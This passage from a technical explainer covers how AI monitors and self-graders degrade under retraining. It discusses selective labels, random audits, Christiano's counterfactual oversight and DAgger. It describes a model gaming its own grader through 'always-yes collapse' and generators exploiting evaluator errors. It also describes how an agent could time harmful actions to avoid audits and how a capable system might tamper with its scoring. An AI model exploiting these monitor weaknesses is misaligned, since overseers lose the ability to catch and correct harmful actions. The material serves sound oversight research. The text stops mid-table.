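As a control, Chen and Pan repeated the experiment with a reward for how well the model could remove artificial noise from its own pictures. The pictures became much less varied, but the GenEval score hardly changed, and sharing weights made no clear difference. So the decline depended on what the reward measured, and training a model on its own scores did not make it inevitable.

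Sharing weights can have a larger effect in text. When Dash and colleagues let a model grade its own answers and trained both roles together without safeguards, the model's IFEval score dropped from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. They attribute the drop to "always-yes collapse", in which the model passes nearly every item on every checklist. The model can raise its reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. The falling score fits this explanation, but it would also fit a verifier that had become unreliable in some other way.

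Freezing the evaluator prevents further training from changing it, but the policy can still find errors the evaluator already had. Chen and Pan let the evaluator train along with the generator for 250 steps and then froze it. This removed 89% of the extra divergence between the model's own scores and the panel's that came from sharing weights. But the panel's scores still fell about as much as with an evaluator that was frozen from the start.

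### Refreshing an evaluator on its own labels

Since a frozen evaluator goes out of date, developers might retrain it regularly on the policy's latest outputs, but those outputs need labels. Chen and Pan tested the easiest source of labels, the evaluator itself. They trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps. After each of the first four rounds, they updated the evaluator on current pictures, using its own verdicts as labels, and then froze it again.

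Agreement with the outside panel recovered briefly after each update, but the recoveries became weaker. The highest correlation was 0.50 in the round after the first update and 0.19 in the round after the fourth (medians of three runs).

Training an evaluator on new inputs doesn't correct its mistakes if it labels those inputs itself. Suppose the generator makes 1,000 pictures and the evaluator approves 900, but only 600 match their prompts. At least 300 of the approvals are then wrong. If the evaluator's verdicts become the training labels, all 900 pictures are labelled correct. The evaluator already fits these labels before the update, and if it learns them perfectly, it will repeat every mistake. If people labelled a random 100 of the 1,000 pictures instead, they would find about 30 or more that the evaluator wrongly approved.

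Self-labelling can still remove random errors. Suppose an evaluator is right 70% of the time on one kind of case, and its errors are independent across attempts. The majority of three attempts is then right about 78% of the time, so training on majority verdicts would improve the evaluator. But if it is right only 30% of the time on another kind of case, the majority is right only about 22% of the time, and the same training would make it worse. Training a policy against an evaluator produces more and more cases of the second kind, since these include the policy's errors that the evaluator wrongly rewards.

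This may explain why the recoveries were short, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers didn't run the same five rounds with labels from the outside panel, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from the source of the labels and how much from 10,000 steps of continuous training. They also tested only one image generator.

### Adding outside evidence

To keep a self-grading model stable, Dash and colleagues made three additions to its training:

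- Gold examples are answers and checklist items for which the correct verdict is already known. The model practises grading on them throughout training.
- Replay examples come from the current policy's answers, with the model's own repeated verdicts as labels. An item counts as passed if at least 75% of the verdicts were "Yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were. The researchers left out anything in between.
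- A penalty lowers the model's tendency to say "Yes" about items on answers that did not pass the whole checklist.

Only the gold examples have outside labels, and they are a fixed set, so they don't change with the policy. The replay examples do, but their labels come from the model itself. Combining the two relies on the gold examples to keep the grading standard roughly right and on the replay examples to extend that standard to new answers.

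With gold examples and the penalty, the model reached 74.8 on IFEval, or 75.6 with a weaker penalty. Adding replay examples raised this to 76.3, and using eight verdicts per item instead of three raised it to 77.0. These runs lasted only 100 steps, whereas the unprotected model scored 55.1 after 400, so the figures don't show that the additions would have prevented the same collapse. The effect of each change is also uncertain. If the score counts whole prompts, its standard error on 541 prompts is nearly two points, more than any single gain in this series.

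Outside evidence can also go directly into the reward. Chen and Pan froze their evaluator after 250 steps, then used the outside panel's score as the reward for one picture in 16 and the evaluator's score for the rest. GenEval rose from 49.5 before training to 54.4, whereas it fell to 44.9 when the panel scored no pictures. Each training step took 2.6 seconds, compared with 7.4 when the panel scored every picture.

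Having the outside panel score all the pictures gave no better results than having it score a quarter of them. GenEval was 51.5 with full coverage and 53.1 with a quarter. The panel's own average score rose by 1.39 standard units with full coverage, compared with 0.12 when it scored one picture in 16. The generator had started to overoptimise the panel as well. An evaluator that shares no weights with the policy still makes errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them once the evaluator is used as a reward. An independent measure of progress has to stay out of the reward, as GenEval did here.

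The researchers got better results by scoring partly noised versions of each picture as well as the finished one, and by choosing which pictures to send to the panel. To choose them, they kept a second copy of the evaluator that continued to change with the generator, and picked the pictures that this copy scored furthest above the frozen one. They also used the panel's scores to estimate a correction for the other pictures. With the panel still scoring about one picture in 16, the generator's GenEval score reached 60.2. Training with a separate vision-language model that judged every picture gave 56.0, and human raters preferred the first system's pictures in 61% of the comparisons where they chose a winner.

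The same failure occurred in a second generator with a different architecture, and the same remedy worked. But both generators make images by a similar process, and the noised versions have no direct counterpart in text. Collecting a small number of outside labels on current outputs should carry over to text more easily.

Chen and Pan also argue that a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting point, can't replace outside evidence. They tried seven penalty strengths, including zero, with five runs at each. In every run, either the panel's score fell noticeably or the model's own score rose less than it did in the runs with outside evidence. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the runs with a penalty used an evaluator that changed with the generator, while the runs with outside evidence used a frozen one. The test also counts a rise in the model's own score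 as learning, although the study shows that this score can rise while quality falls.

Outside evidence can also come from people who judge the current policy's behaviour, as in interactive imitation learning, or from reweighting existing labels.

### How can an evaluator improve without outside labels?

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. A language model acted as both generator and verifier while training on mathematics problems without an answer key, and more than 90% of its rewards were correct throughout. Under an older method that relies on majority voting alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

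CoVerRL works as follows:

1. The model answers a problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model then acts as a verifier and checks the reasoning of several solutions that gave this answer. If it approves no more than half of them, the problem drops out of that round of training.
3. For the remaining problems, the verifier trains on solutions with the most common answer, which count as correct, and on a solution with the rarest answer, which counts as incorrect.
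4. The generator trains to give the most common answer, and also practises revising solutions that the verifier rejected.

Unlike in the image experiment, the labels come from voting as well as from the verifier's verdicts. Voting adds information because correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. The rarest answer is therefore very likely to be wrong, which makes it a fairly reliable negative example for the verifier. The verifier can sometimes find a mistake in the reasoning even when most of the solutions contain it.

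The 90% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it measures the accuracy of rewards, not labels, and a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but 10 of the 32 solutions say 15, 4 say 12, and the other 18 give various other wrong answers. The label is then 15. The 10 solutions that match it are wrongly rewarded, and the 4 correct ones wrongly get nothing. But the other 18 rightly get nothing, so 56% of the rewards are correct. Pan and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", a term from earlier work on majority voting.

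If a share $L$ of the labels is right, and a share $h$ of the rewards is right for problems with a wrong label, the overall reward accuracy is

$$L + (1-L)h.$$

With majority voting alone, about 70% of the labels were right throughout, so a fall in reward accuracy from 95% to 80% means that $h$ fell from about 83% to 33%. As the model's answers became more uniform, fewer of them differed from a wrong label. With CoVerRL, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% in a small model. At 88%, a reward accuracy of 90% requires an $h$ of only about 17%.

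Part of the improvement in the labels may come from dropping problems. If 25 of 100 problems have a wrong label, discarding 15 of those and 2 of the others raises label accuracy from 75% to 88% without correcting any labels. The model still improved, solving 69.0% of problems in the MATH500 benchmark on its first attempt, compared with 65.1% for majority voting alone and 53.5% before training.

The trained verifier was more accurate on problems that the model could often solve. On MATH500, its accuracy rose from 56% to 81% with training. Approving every solution would have been right 53.5% of the time before training and 69% after. On the much harder AIME24 problems, the verifier's accuracy rose from 12% to 49%, but the trained model solved only about 10% of these on its first attempt. If the 49% refers to those attempts, rejecting every solution would have been right about 90% of the time,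 and the trained verifier must have approved at least 45% of the wrong solutions.

Li and colleagues got a similar result with their own method when they let the verifier train. The verifier learned from problems on which at least 60% of the answers agreed, where the majority is usually right, and helped choose labels for problems on which fewer than 40% agreed. Late in training, about 80% of the rewards were still correct, compared with about 40% for majority voting alone. Voting did much better in the other study, at 80%, but that study used different models and training problems.

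Outside labels still had some value. A 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 42.5% of the problems in six benchmarks after training without an answer key, and 45.6% after ordinary training with one. The gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model (44.4% against 50.6%). After an additional phase of training focused on single attempts, the smaller model scored higher than it did with ordinary training on the three benchmarks reported.

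Neither method can detect an error that most of the solutions contain and the verifier accepts. Training then teaches the generator to repeat the error and the verifier to approve it, as in the image experiment.

The approach would be much harder to use for a monitor that judges whether an agent's actions are harmful. Several attempts at a task don't have to end in the same action, and the most common action may be the harmful one. Voting on the monitor's verdicts instead would not produce lucky hits, because there are only two possible verdicts. Any verdict that differs from a wrong label is right, so every reward based on that label is wrong. This makes $h$ zero in the formula, and the rewards are only as accurate as the labels.

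## What is lost when the monitor decides which cases are labelled?

The cheapest way to get new labels for a monitor is to review only the cases it flags. In the running example, reviewers would check 200 of the agent's 10,000 actions and find that 60 were harmful. If the engineers count the other 9,800 as harmless because nobody checked them, they get these records:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
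|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 9,800 |

The monitor flagged every action labelled harmful, so its measured recall is 100%, but it caught only 60 of the 100 actions that were actually harmful, so its true recall is 60%. The 40 it missed go into the next training set as examples of harmless behaviour, and the next monitor learns to let similar actions through.

The loss can grow with each round. Suppose the agent behaves the same way after every retraining, and each new monitor catches 60% of the actions labelled as harmful in its training data and no others. Successive monitors would catch 60, 36 and then about 22 of the 100 harmful actions, yet each would have a measured recall of 100%.

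Engineers can avoid the false labels by leaving unflagged actions out of the data, but then they can't calculate recall. None or all of the 9,800 unflagged actions might be harmful, so recall could be anywhere between 0.6% and 100%. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer only to a range. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a single answer is possible if labels are missing at random, meaning that only recorded information affects which cases are labelled, and if every kind of case has a real chance of being labelled. A fixed alarm threshold violates the second condition, because actions that score below it are never labelled.

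### Selective labels in bail decisions

The standard example of selective labels comes from American courts. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to appear in court. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Judges may also notice things that are not recorded in the court's database, so a released defendant can differ from a detained one with an identical record.

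*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes a method called contraction for comparing a predictive model with human judges despite the missing outcomes. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that judges' caseloads are comparable. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 100 fail to appear, and a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 80 fail to appear. Contraction starts with the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 100 that the model rates as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are all known because the lenient judge released them. If 45 of the 100 removed had failed to appear, 55 failures remain, compared with the stricter judge's 80, so the model has done better at the same release rate.

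Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method can't assess a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge, because the outcomes for such a rule don't exist.

The operator of a monitor could create similar variation by randomly assigning different alarm thresholds to sessions. The lowest threshold would produce the most reviews, and engineers could use the labels from those reviews to compare any stricter rules. They would still learn nothing about actions that score below the lowest threshold.

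Later work also relies on cases being assigned to decision-makers nearly at random. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes, and reports more accurate predictions as a result. The problem still affects evaluation because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system usually come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

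### Runaway feedback

Selective labels do more damage when past discoveries determine where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police officers to places where they have previously recorded crime. The paper models this with an urn, in which the proportions of red and black balls represent the recorded crime in two neighbourhoods. Each day, the software draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour.

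When two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols that predictive policing software sends to each in the long run depends on its starting data and on luck, so its estimates never converge on equal rates. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the software ends up sending patrols only to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The busier area had 56.7% of the incidents, but the urn started with 609 balls for that area and 379 for the other, in line with past police records. On the first day, the software would choose the busier area 62% of the time, and about 68% of the newly discovered crime would be there. The imbalance grew until every officer went to the busier area.

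Crimes reported by residents reduce the effect, because people can report them no matter where the police are, but they don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of police visits in the long run.

A review team could make the same mistake by dividing its time between file edits and network commands according to how much harm it has already found in each. User complaints would correspond to residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports match the true crime rate, but acknowledge that real reporting is skewed. Complaints about an agent are probably skewed too, since users will notice a deleted folder sooner than a leaked password.

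The proposed remedy is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the software drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. Both areas then contribute records in proportion to their crime rates. With this filter, the simulated urns converged to the correct shares. The forecasts of PredPol, a commercial policing program, were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct value instead of drifting away from it.

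### Alarms that prevent what they predict

A label can also be wrong for a case that somebody did check. Suppose the monitor blocks every action it flags, and engineers label each action by whether harm followed. Blocking the 60 harmful actions prevents the harm, so the engineers label all 60 correct alarms as false. The 40 missed actions do cause harm. A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would flag the 40 and miss the 60. If the agent repeated the same actions, retraining would go back and forth as it did with the drone's alarm, and recall would alternate between 60% and 40%.

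Many alarms only reduce the chance of harm, for example by warning a user. The next table assumes that all harm which does occur gets recorded:

| Share of flagged harms prevented | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 15% | 43% |
| 90% | 3% | 13% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The monitor is equally good at recognising harmful actions in every row. Only the response to its alarms improves, and the measurements get worse.

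Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict a patient's risk. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, explain that staff who act on a prediction can change the outcome it predicted. The more effective the model and the treatment, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. Lenert and colleagues therefore warn that refitting the model to new data may not be the best response, and suggest including the treatment in the model.

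*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when hospitals refit a risk score after doctors have acted on it. In one example, a score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, so doctors take patients off it. A new score, fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, then underestimates the drug's danger.

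Let $\rho_e$ be the risk that version $e$ of the score gives to a certain kind of patient. If each version learns perfectly from the outcomes under the previous one, then

$$\rho_e = h(\rho_{e-1}),$$

where $h$ gives the risk that remains after doctors have acted on a prediction. A higher prediction leads to more treatment and so to a lower remaining risk. Suppose the untreated risk is 40% and treatment lowers it by half of whatever the score predicts, so that $h(\rho) = 0.4 - 0.5\rho$. Successive scores are 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and they settle at about 27%. That value is performatively stable, but doctors who see it treat the patient less than they did when the score was 40%, which brought the risk down to 20%.

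Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope of $h$ is −1 or lower at the point where the scores would settle, the scores normally end up alternating between two values. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce a score that performs worse in practice, so a hospital might keep an inferior model.

A simulation with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions suggests that the effect can be large. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that, after retraining, a model for predicting deaths lost between 9% and 39% of specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged). The treatment effects were simulated, so these figures don't measure what has happened in any hospital.

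*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, calls predictions self-fulfilling when they cause the predicted outcome and self-negating when they prevent it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model estimates a 9% chance of survival, and doctors use a blood-oxygenating machine only for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies, and the death is then used as evidence in building the model's next version.

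A robot's failure predictor could appear to confirm itself in a similar way. If an alarm aborts the attempt and the software records every aborted attempt as a failure, every alarm looks correct. In the running example, the measured precision of the 200 alarms would be 100% under this rule, 0% if the label depended on whether harm followed, and 30% if reviewers judged the attempted action itself.

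Judging the attempted action is usually the best choice for an agent, because reviewers can often tell from a command and its context that it would have done harm. For outcomes that reviewers can't judge this way, such as whether a drone would have crashed, Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a group of cases in which nobody acts on the score. An operator who let a random 5% of flagged actions run would, on average, allow 3 of the 60 harmful ones. Running the flagged actions in a copy of the agent's environment would be safer, provided the copy is realistic enough for the harm to show.

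### What a random audit can find

In a random audit, reviewers label a randomly chosen share of live cases, whether or not the monitor flagged them. In the running example, reviewers already check all 200 flagged actions, so the audit only has to cover the other 9,800. Checking a random 5% of these adds 490 reviews. The sample will contain 2 of the 40 missed harms on average, and if it contains exactly 2, the operator can estimate that the monitor missed $2/0.05 = 40$ in total.

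That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases. The number of rare events in a random sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so finding 2 gives a 95% range of 0.24 to 7.22 for the expected number. If the expected number were lower, the chance of finding 2 or more would be under 2.5%, and if it were higher, the chance of finding 2 or fewer would be under 2.5%. Multiplying both limits by 20 gives a range of about 5 to 144 missed harms, which puts the monitor's recall between 29% ($60/204$) and 92% ($60/65$).

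More reviews narrow the range, but slowly:

| Audit of unflagged actions | Extra reviews | Missed harms found | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one batch | 490 | 2 | 29–92% |
| 20% of one batch | 1,960 | 8 | 43–78% |
| 5% of ten similar batches | 4,900 | 20 | 49–71% |

The last row assumes that neither the agent nor the monitor changes over ten batches, or 100,000 actions. A team that updates either of them every week may never collect enough comparable cases.

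About 13% of the 5% audits would find no missed harm. The upper limit would still be about 74 missed harms, which means recall could be as low as 45%, so an operator could not take this result as proof that the monitor catches everything. The audit would still improve on the original records, which were compatible with a recall of 0.6%.

### Weighting each case by its chance of review

The step from 2 harms to 40 is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that reviewers check action $i$. Let $A_i$ be 1 if they do check it and 0 if they don't, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimated number of harmful actions is

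$$\hat{H} = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\, y_i.$$

The average value of $A_i$ is $\pi_i$, so the two cancel and the average value of $\hat{H}$ is $\sum_i y_i$, the true number. In the example, reviewers check every flagged action, so each has a weight of 1, and they check each unflagged action with probability 0.05, so each has a weight of 20. The estimate is $60 \times 1 + 2 \times 20 = 100$.

Engineers can train the next monitor in the same way, by replacing $y_i$ with the monitor's loss on action $i$. The 690 reviewed actions then represent all 10,000, since $200 \times 1 + 490 \times 20 = 10{,}000$. But the audit found only two missed harms, and each now counts 20 times, so a flexible monitor may learn irrelevant details of those two commands.

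Reweighting requires that every case had some chance of being labelled, as it does under covariate shift. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that selective labels commonly break this requirement, because in some cases the decision seems so clear that people always make the choice that leaves the outcome unobserved. Reweighting also requires that nothing outside the records influenced the selection. A random audit meets both requirements by design, and the operator knows the exact weights from having set the selection probabilities.

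Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a variant of the same method, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Discarding records wastes more data than weighting them does. To give all actions in the example an equal chance of entering the training data, a filter would have to drop 95% of the flagged ones, including about 57 of the 60 known harms.

The audit rate can vary among unflagged actions. Suppose that 30 of the 40 missed harms are among the 800 unflagged actions with the highest risk scores. Dividing the 490 reviews equally between those 800 and the other 9,000 would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed harms from about 28 to about 21. Using all the reviews on the 800 would be a mistake, because the audit could never find the other 10 harms, and the estimate of recall would average about 67% however long the audit continued.

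### Counterfactual oversight

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building random audits into a system's continuing training. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* contains his description, which applied to a monitor works as follows:

1. The monitor gives its verdict on a live case.
2. The software then decides at random whether to audit that case, in a way that the monitor can't predict.
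3. If the draw selects the case, a person labels it.
4. The labelled case becomes training data, and the monitor goes on learning while in use.

The order of the first two steps matters. If $X$ is the case, $V$ is the monitor's verdict and $A = 1$ means that the draw selects the case, then an unpredictable draw ensures that

$$P(X, V \mid A = 1) = P(X, V).$$

Audit cases drawn at random have the same distribution as all the others. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that training and test data can't noticeably differ, so a system that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. An ordinary test set offers no such guarantee, because the system might recognise the test cases and treat them differently. When a monitor watches an agent, the agent should also be unable to predict which cases will be audited. Otherwise it could save its harmful actions for the cases that won't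 be.

The equation holds only if reviewers audit all cases at the same rate. If they check every flagged action and 5% of the rest, engineers must give each checked action a weight of 1 if it was flagged and 20 if it was not, to correct for the unequal rates.

Christiano expected the full scheme to be overkill in most applications, and doubted that anyone would need a cryptographic random-number generator for it. He wanted to know whether a solution with fairly low overhead would still work for very capable systems, which might exploit any predictable difference between training and use.

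In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) restated the idea for an oracle, a system that only answers questions. He lists supervised training, online learning and random selection as its essential parts, and adds that the oracle must not influence the labels, so its answer stays hidden until somebody has produced the label independently. Without this rule, an oracle could score well by making self-fulfilling predictions.

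Selecting cases at random doesn't by itself keep the monitor's verdict from affecting the label. A blocked command causes no harm, so an audit that labels outcomes would still count the alarm as false, even if the command would have caused harm had it run. Instead, the software could pause each selected action and have a reviewer decide about it without seeing the verdict. This works for labels that rest on judgement, but outcome labels require the action to run somewhere.

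Wei Dai originally argued that a secure, automatic comparison of answer and label would make cheating impossible for the oracle. Alex Turner objected that the comparison runs on a physical computer, which a capable system might tamper with. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't reward such tampering, so the concern was what goal the system had acquired in training. Wei Dai came to agree that this problem was unsolved. A system whose goal is accurate answers and one whose goal is a good recorded score behave identically in every audited case without tampering, so the audits can't distinguish them.

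### Rare harms, late labels and wrong labels

The guarantee covers average behaviour, so it is weak against rare harms. With a 5% audit, a particular kind of missed harm has to occur 59 times before reviewers have a 95% chance of having seen it at least once. That may be acceptable when the harm is a deleted temporary file. But if a single occurrence could destroy a company's data, an audit after the action comes too late, and examples of that harm have to come from somewhere other than live use.

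Labelling delay adds to this. Suppose an agent starts to misuse a command four times a day and the monitor misses it every time. A 5% audit will select one of these cases after about five days on average. If reviewers then take two weeks to label it, the agent will have misused the command about 76 times before the monitor can learn from it. Wei Dai acknowledges that an oracle may perform very badly while it is adjusting to a change.

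Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the harms they are looking for. Of the 490 audited actions, about 488 are harmless. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of these as harmful, they report about 7 missed harms instead of 2. The operator then estimates 138 missed harms and a recall of 30%, when the true recall is 60%. A second review of the 7 reported cases would remove most of this error with little extra work.

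Harms that reviewers miss are harder to correct for. If reviewers overlook half of the flagged harms and half of the unflagged ones, the estimate of recall is still right on average, although the estimated number of harms is too low. But reviewers may mainly overlook the subtle cases that also get past the monitor. If they recognise all 60 flagged harms but only 20 of the 40 unflagged ones, the estimated recall is 75%, when the true figure is 60%. Selecting cases at random or labelling more of them will not reveal errors that the reviewers share with the monitor.

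When a monitor's verdicts change how an agent behaves, an audit that samples live cases works better than a fixed test set. If a blocked agent tries another route, the audit can sample that attempt too, so it keeps up with the behaviour the verdicts cause. However, its results apply only to the monitor now in use. A new monitor will block different actions and prompt different attempts, so engineers have to restart the audit each time they retrain and redeploy.

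### Why a drift alarm can't replace an audit

Reviewers are expensive, so operators may prefer software that watches for changes in the data without any labels. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, describe a good example for robots. A neural network tries to tell recent data from older data. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and will be right half the time. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, the software calculates

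$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

Each right guess multiplies $M_n$ by about 1.46, and each wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so the expected value of $M_n$ stays at 1 if there is no change. The alarm sounds if $M_n$ reaches 100, and the chance that it ever sounds without a change is at most 1%.

Hindy and colleagues tested the alarm in a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. When they added noise to the camera images, the alarm sounded after about 15 samples on average, compared with 38 for an older method. When they moved the aircraft to a new airport, it sounded after about 22, compared with 63. Neither method gave any false alarms. The researchers also ran separate alarms on the system's inputs and outputs, which helped to distinguish a failing sensor from a new environment.

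A drift alarm of this kind can detect that the data have changed, but not whether the monitor's verdicts are right. The monitor in the running example has missed 40% of harmful actions from the beginning, yet the alarm stays silent as long as the agent's behaviour stays the same. It also stays silent if a label changes while the inputs remain the same, as when a new flying policy makes a crash from a familiar position much less likely. But it may sound when the agent moves to a new kind of work that the monitor judges well.

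Rare harms can increase sharply without setting off the alarm. If the agent begins to take 40 more harmful actions in every 10,000 and the monitor misses them all, recall falls from 60% to 43%, but only 0.4% of the agent's actions have changed. Even an ideal network would be right barely more than half the time, and $M_n$ tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. A more sensitive formula could detect smaller changes, but it would need far more data and still couldn't show whether the new actions were harmful.

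If a drift alarm sounds, operators could raise the audit rate from 5% to 20% for a while and stop pooling new results with those from before the change.

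## How does interactive imitation learning retrain a monitor?

Interactive imitation learning trains a learner on situations it has reached itself, using labels from an expert. To retrain a monitor this way, engineers run it with the agent it watches, ask reviewers to judge the resulting commands, and train the next version on the reviewers' verdicts. A random audit also samples live cases under the current monitor, so its reviews can serve as training data too.

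### DAgger step by step

The best-known method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", by Ross and colleagues. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert controls the system for one round, and engineers train a first policy to copy the expert's actions.
2. The newest policy then controls the system, and software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action he or she would have taken there.
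4. Engineers add the new labels to those from all earlier rounds.
5. They train the next policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, they test all the policies and keep the best one.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where karts can fall off the track. A controller trained only on a human's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger and one newly labelled lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

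In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller cloned from it often got stuck against an obstacle and had no examples of how to get away. Under DAgger, the learner got stuck in the same places at first, but the expert then labelled those states and the learner learned to get out.

### The no-regret guarantee

Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that controls the system in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of a policy $\pi$ in the states visited in that round. After $N$ rounds, a no-regret method satisfies

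$$\frac{\ell_1(\pi_1)+\dots+\ell_N(\pi_N)}{N} \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N,$$

where $\gamma_N$ approaches zero as $N$ grows. The left-hand side is the average loss of the policies that actually ran, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best on average over the rounds up to now. This rule has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a positive minimum curvature.

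The guarantee follows in one step. The best of the $N$ policies can't be worse than their average, so

$$\min_i\ \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

Since $\pi_i$ controlled the system in round $i$, the left-hand side is an error rate on the learner's own states. The better of the two bounds on compounding errors, $uT\varepsilon$, therefore applies. (The first round, which the expert controls, adds a further term that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.)

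Suppose the best policy in hindsight disagrees with the expert in 0.5% of states, and $\gamma_N$ is 0.1%. At least one of the policies has an error rate of at most 0.6% on its own states. In sessions of 100 steps with $u = 1$, its extra cost is at most 0.6. If engineers had instead measured an error rate of 0.5% on the expert's states, the general bound on the extra cost would be 50.

The guarantee covers one of the policies, not necessarily the last, so a team that always deploys its newest version can't rely on it. It is also of little use if no single policy fits the states from all the rounds, because $\varepsilon_N$ is then large. Neural networks usually don't meet the curvature condition, and the number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The experiments needed far fewer rounds than that, but they used linear models, which do have a strongly convex loss.

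### The same loop for a monitor

None of these experiments trained a monitor. The table adapts DAgger to a gating monitor, treating the agent and the monitor as a joint policy, as in the error bounds.

| | DAgger for a kart | DAgger for a gating monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | The steering policy | The monitor |
| Expert | A human driver | A reviewer |
| State | A game image | A proposed command and its context |
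| Label | The driver's steering angle | The reviewer's verdict on the command |
| What runs during collection | The newest steering policy | The current agent with the newest monitor, whose verdicts take effect |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. If engineers switch off the monitor while collecting data, the log won't contain the agent's second attempts after a refusal, which the monitor will have to judge in use. A passive monitor doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so a new round is necessary only when the agent or its work changes.

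Reviewers have to label commands the monitor allowed as well as those it blocked, and they should not see its verdicts. They don't have to label all 10,000 actions in a round, because a correctly weighted random sample represents the rest.

An unfinished monitor will allow some harmful commands during collection. DAgger can optionally reduce this risk by letting the expert's choice take effect with probability $\beta_i$ in round $i$, and the learner's choice otherwise. The guarantee still holds as long as the average of the $\beta_i$ approaches zero. For a monitor, the reviewer's verdict might take effect in half of the cases in the second round and a quarter in the third.

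Letting the expert share control with the learner can also make the data more varied. Halving the expert's share each round took Mario slightly further than giving the learner full control from the second round (3,030 units against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 units long). Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, too much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place. A poor first monitor could similarly fill the log with the agent's repeated attempts by refusing harmless commands.

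One of the experiments resembles a monitor that relies on its own previous verdict. A model read handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous letter as an additional input. Without that input, it identified 82% of letters. With it, the model identified 83.6% when training supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when DAgger supplied the model's own guess. A monitor that receives its earlier verdicts should likewise train on the verdicts it gave, including the wrong ones.

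The proof assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. If engineers also update the agent between rounds, the regret formula still holds, because it allows the losses to change in any way, but it now describes an average over different agents. After ten rounds, an average error rate of 1% could mean that the monitor made no mistakes with the first nine agents and was wrong 10% of the time with the tenth, the only one still in use.

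### Do labels from old rounds stay correct?

DAgger can keep all its data because its labels don't depend on the learner. The right steering angle for an image is the same whichever policy was driving the kart. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts this with most reinforcement learning, which trains only on fresh data.

The label "this command is harmful" usually stays correct when the watched system changes, as a steering angle label does, so it is sound to train the monitor on data pooled from all rounds. Discarding old rounds would lose examples of rare harms, and the monitor might forget how to recognise them. But whether the system "will fail from here" depends on its current policy, so labels of that kind from old rounds can mislead the monitor.

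Suppose that a drone passes through the same position 100 times in each of three rounds. It crashes 40 times in the first round, 20 times in the second and 5 times in the third, because its flying policy improves. A monitor for the third policy should estimate a risk of 5%. Engineers have four options:

| Treatment of old rounds | Estimated risk | Labels used |
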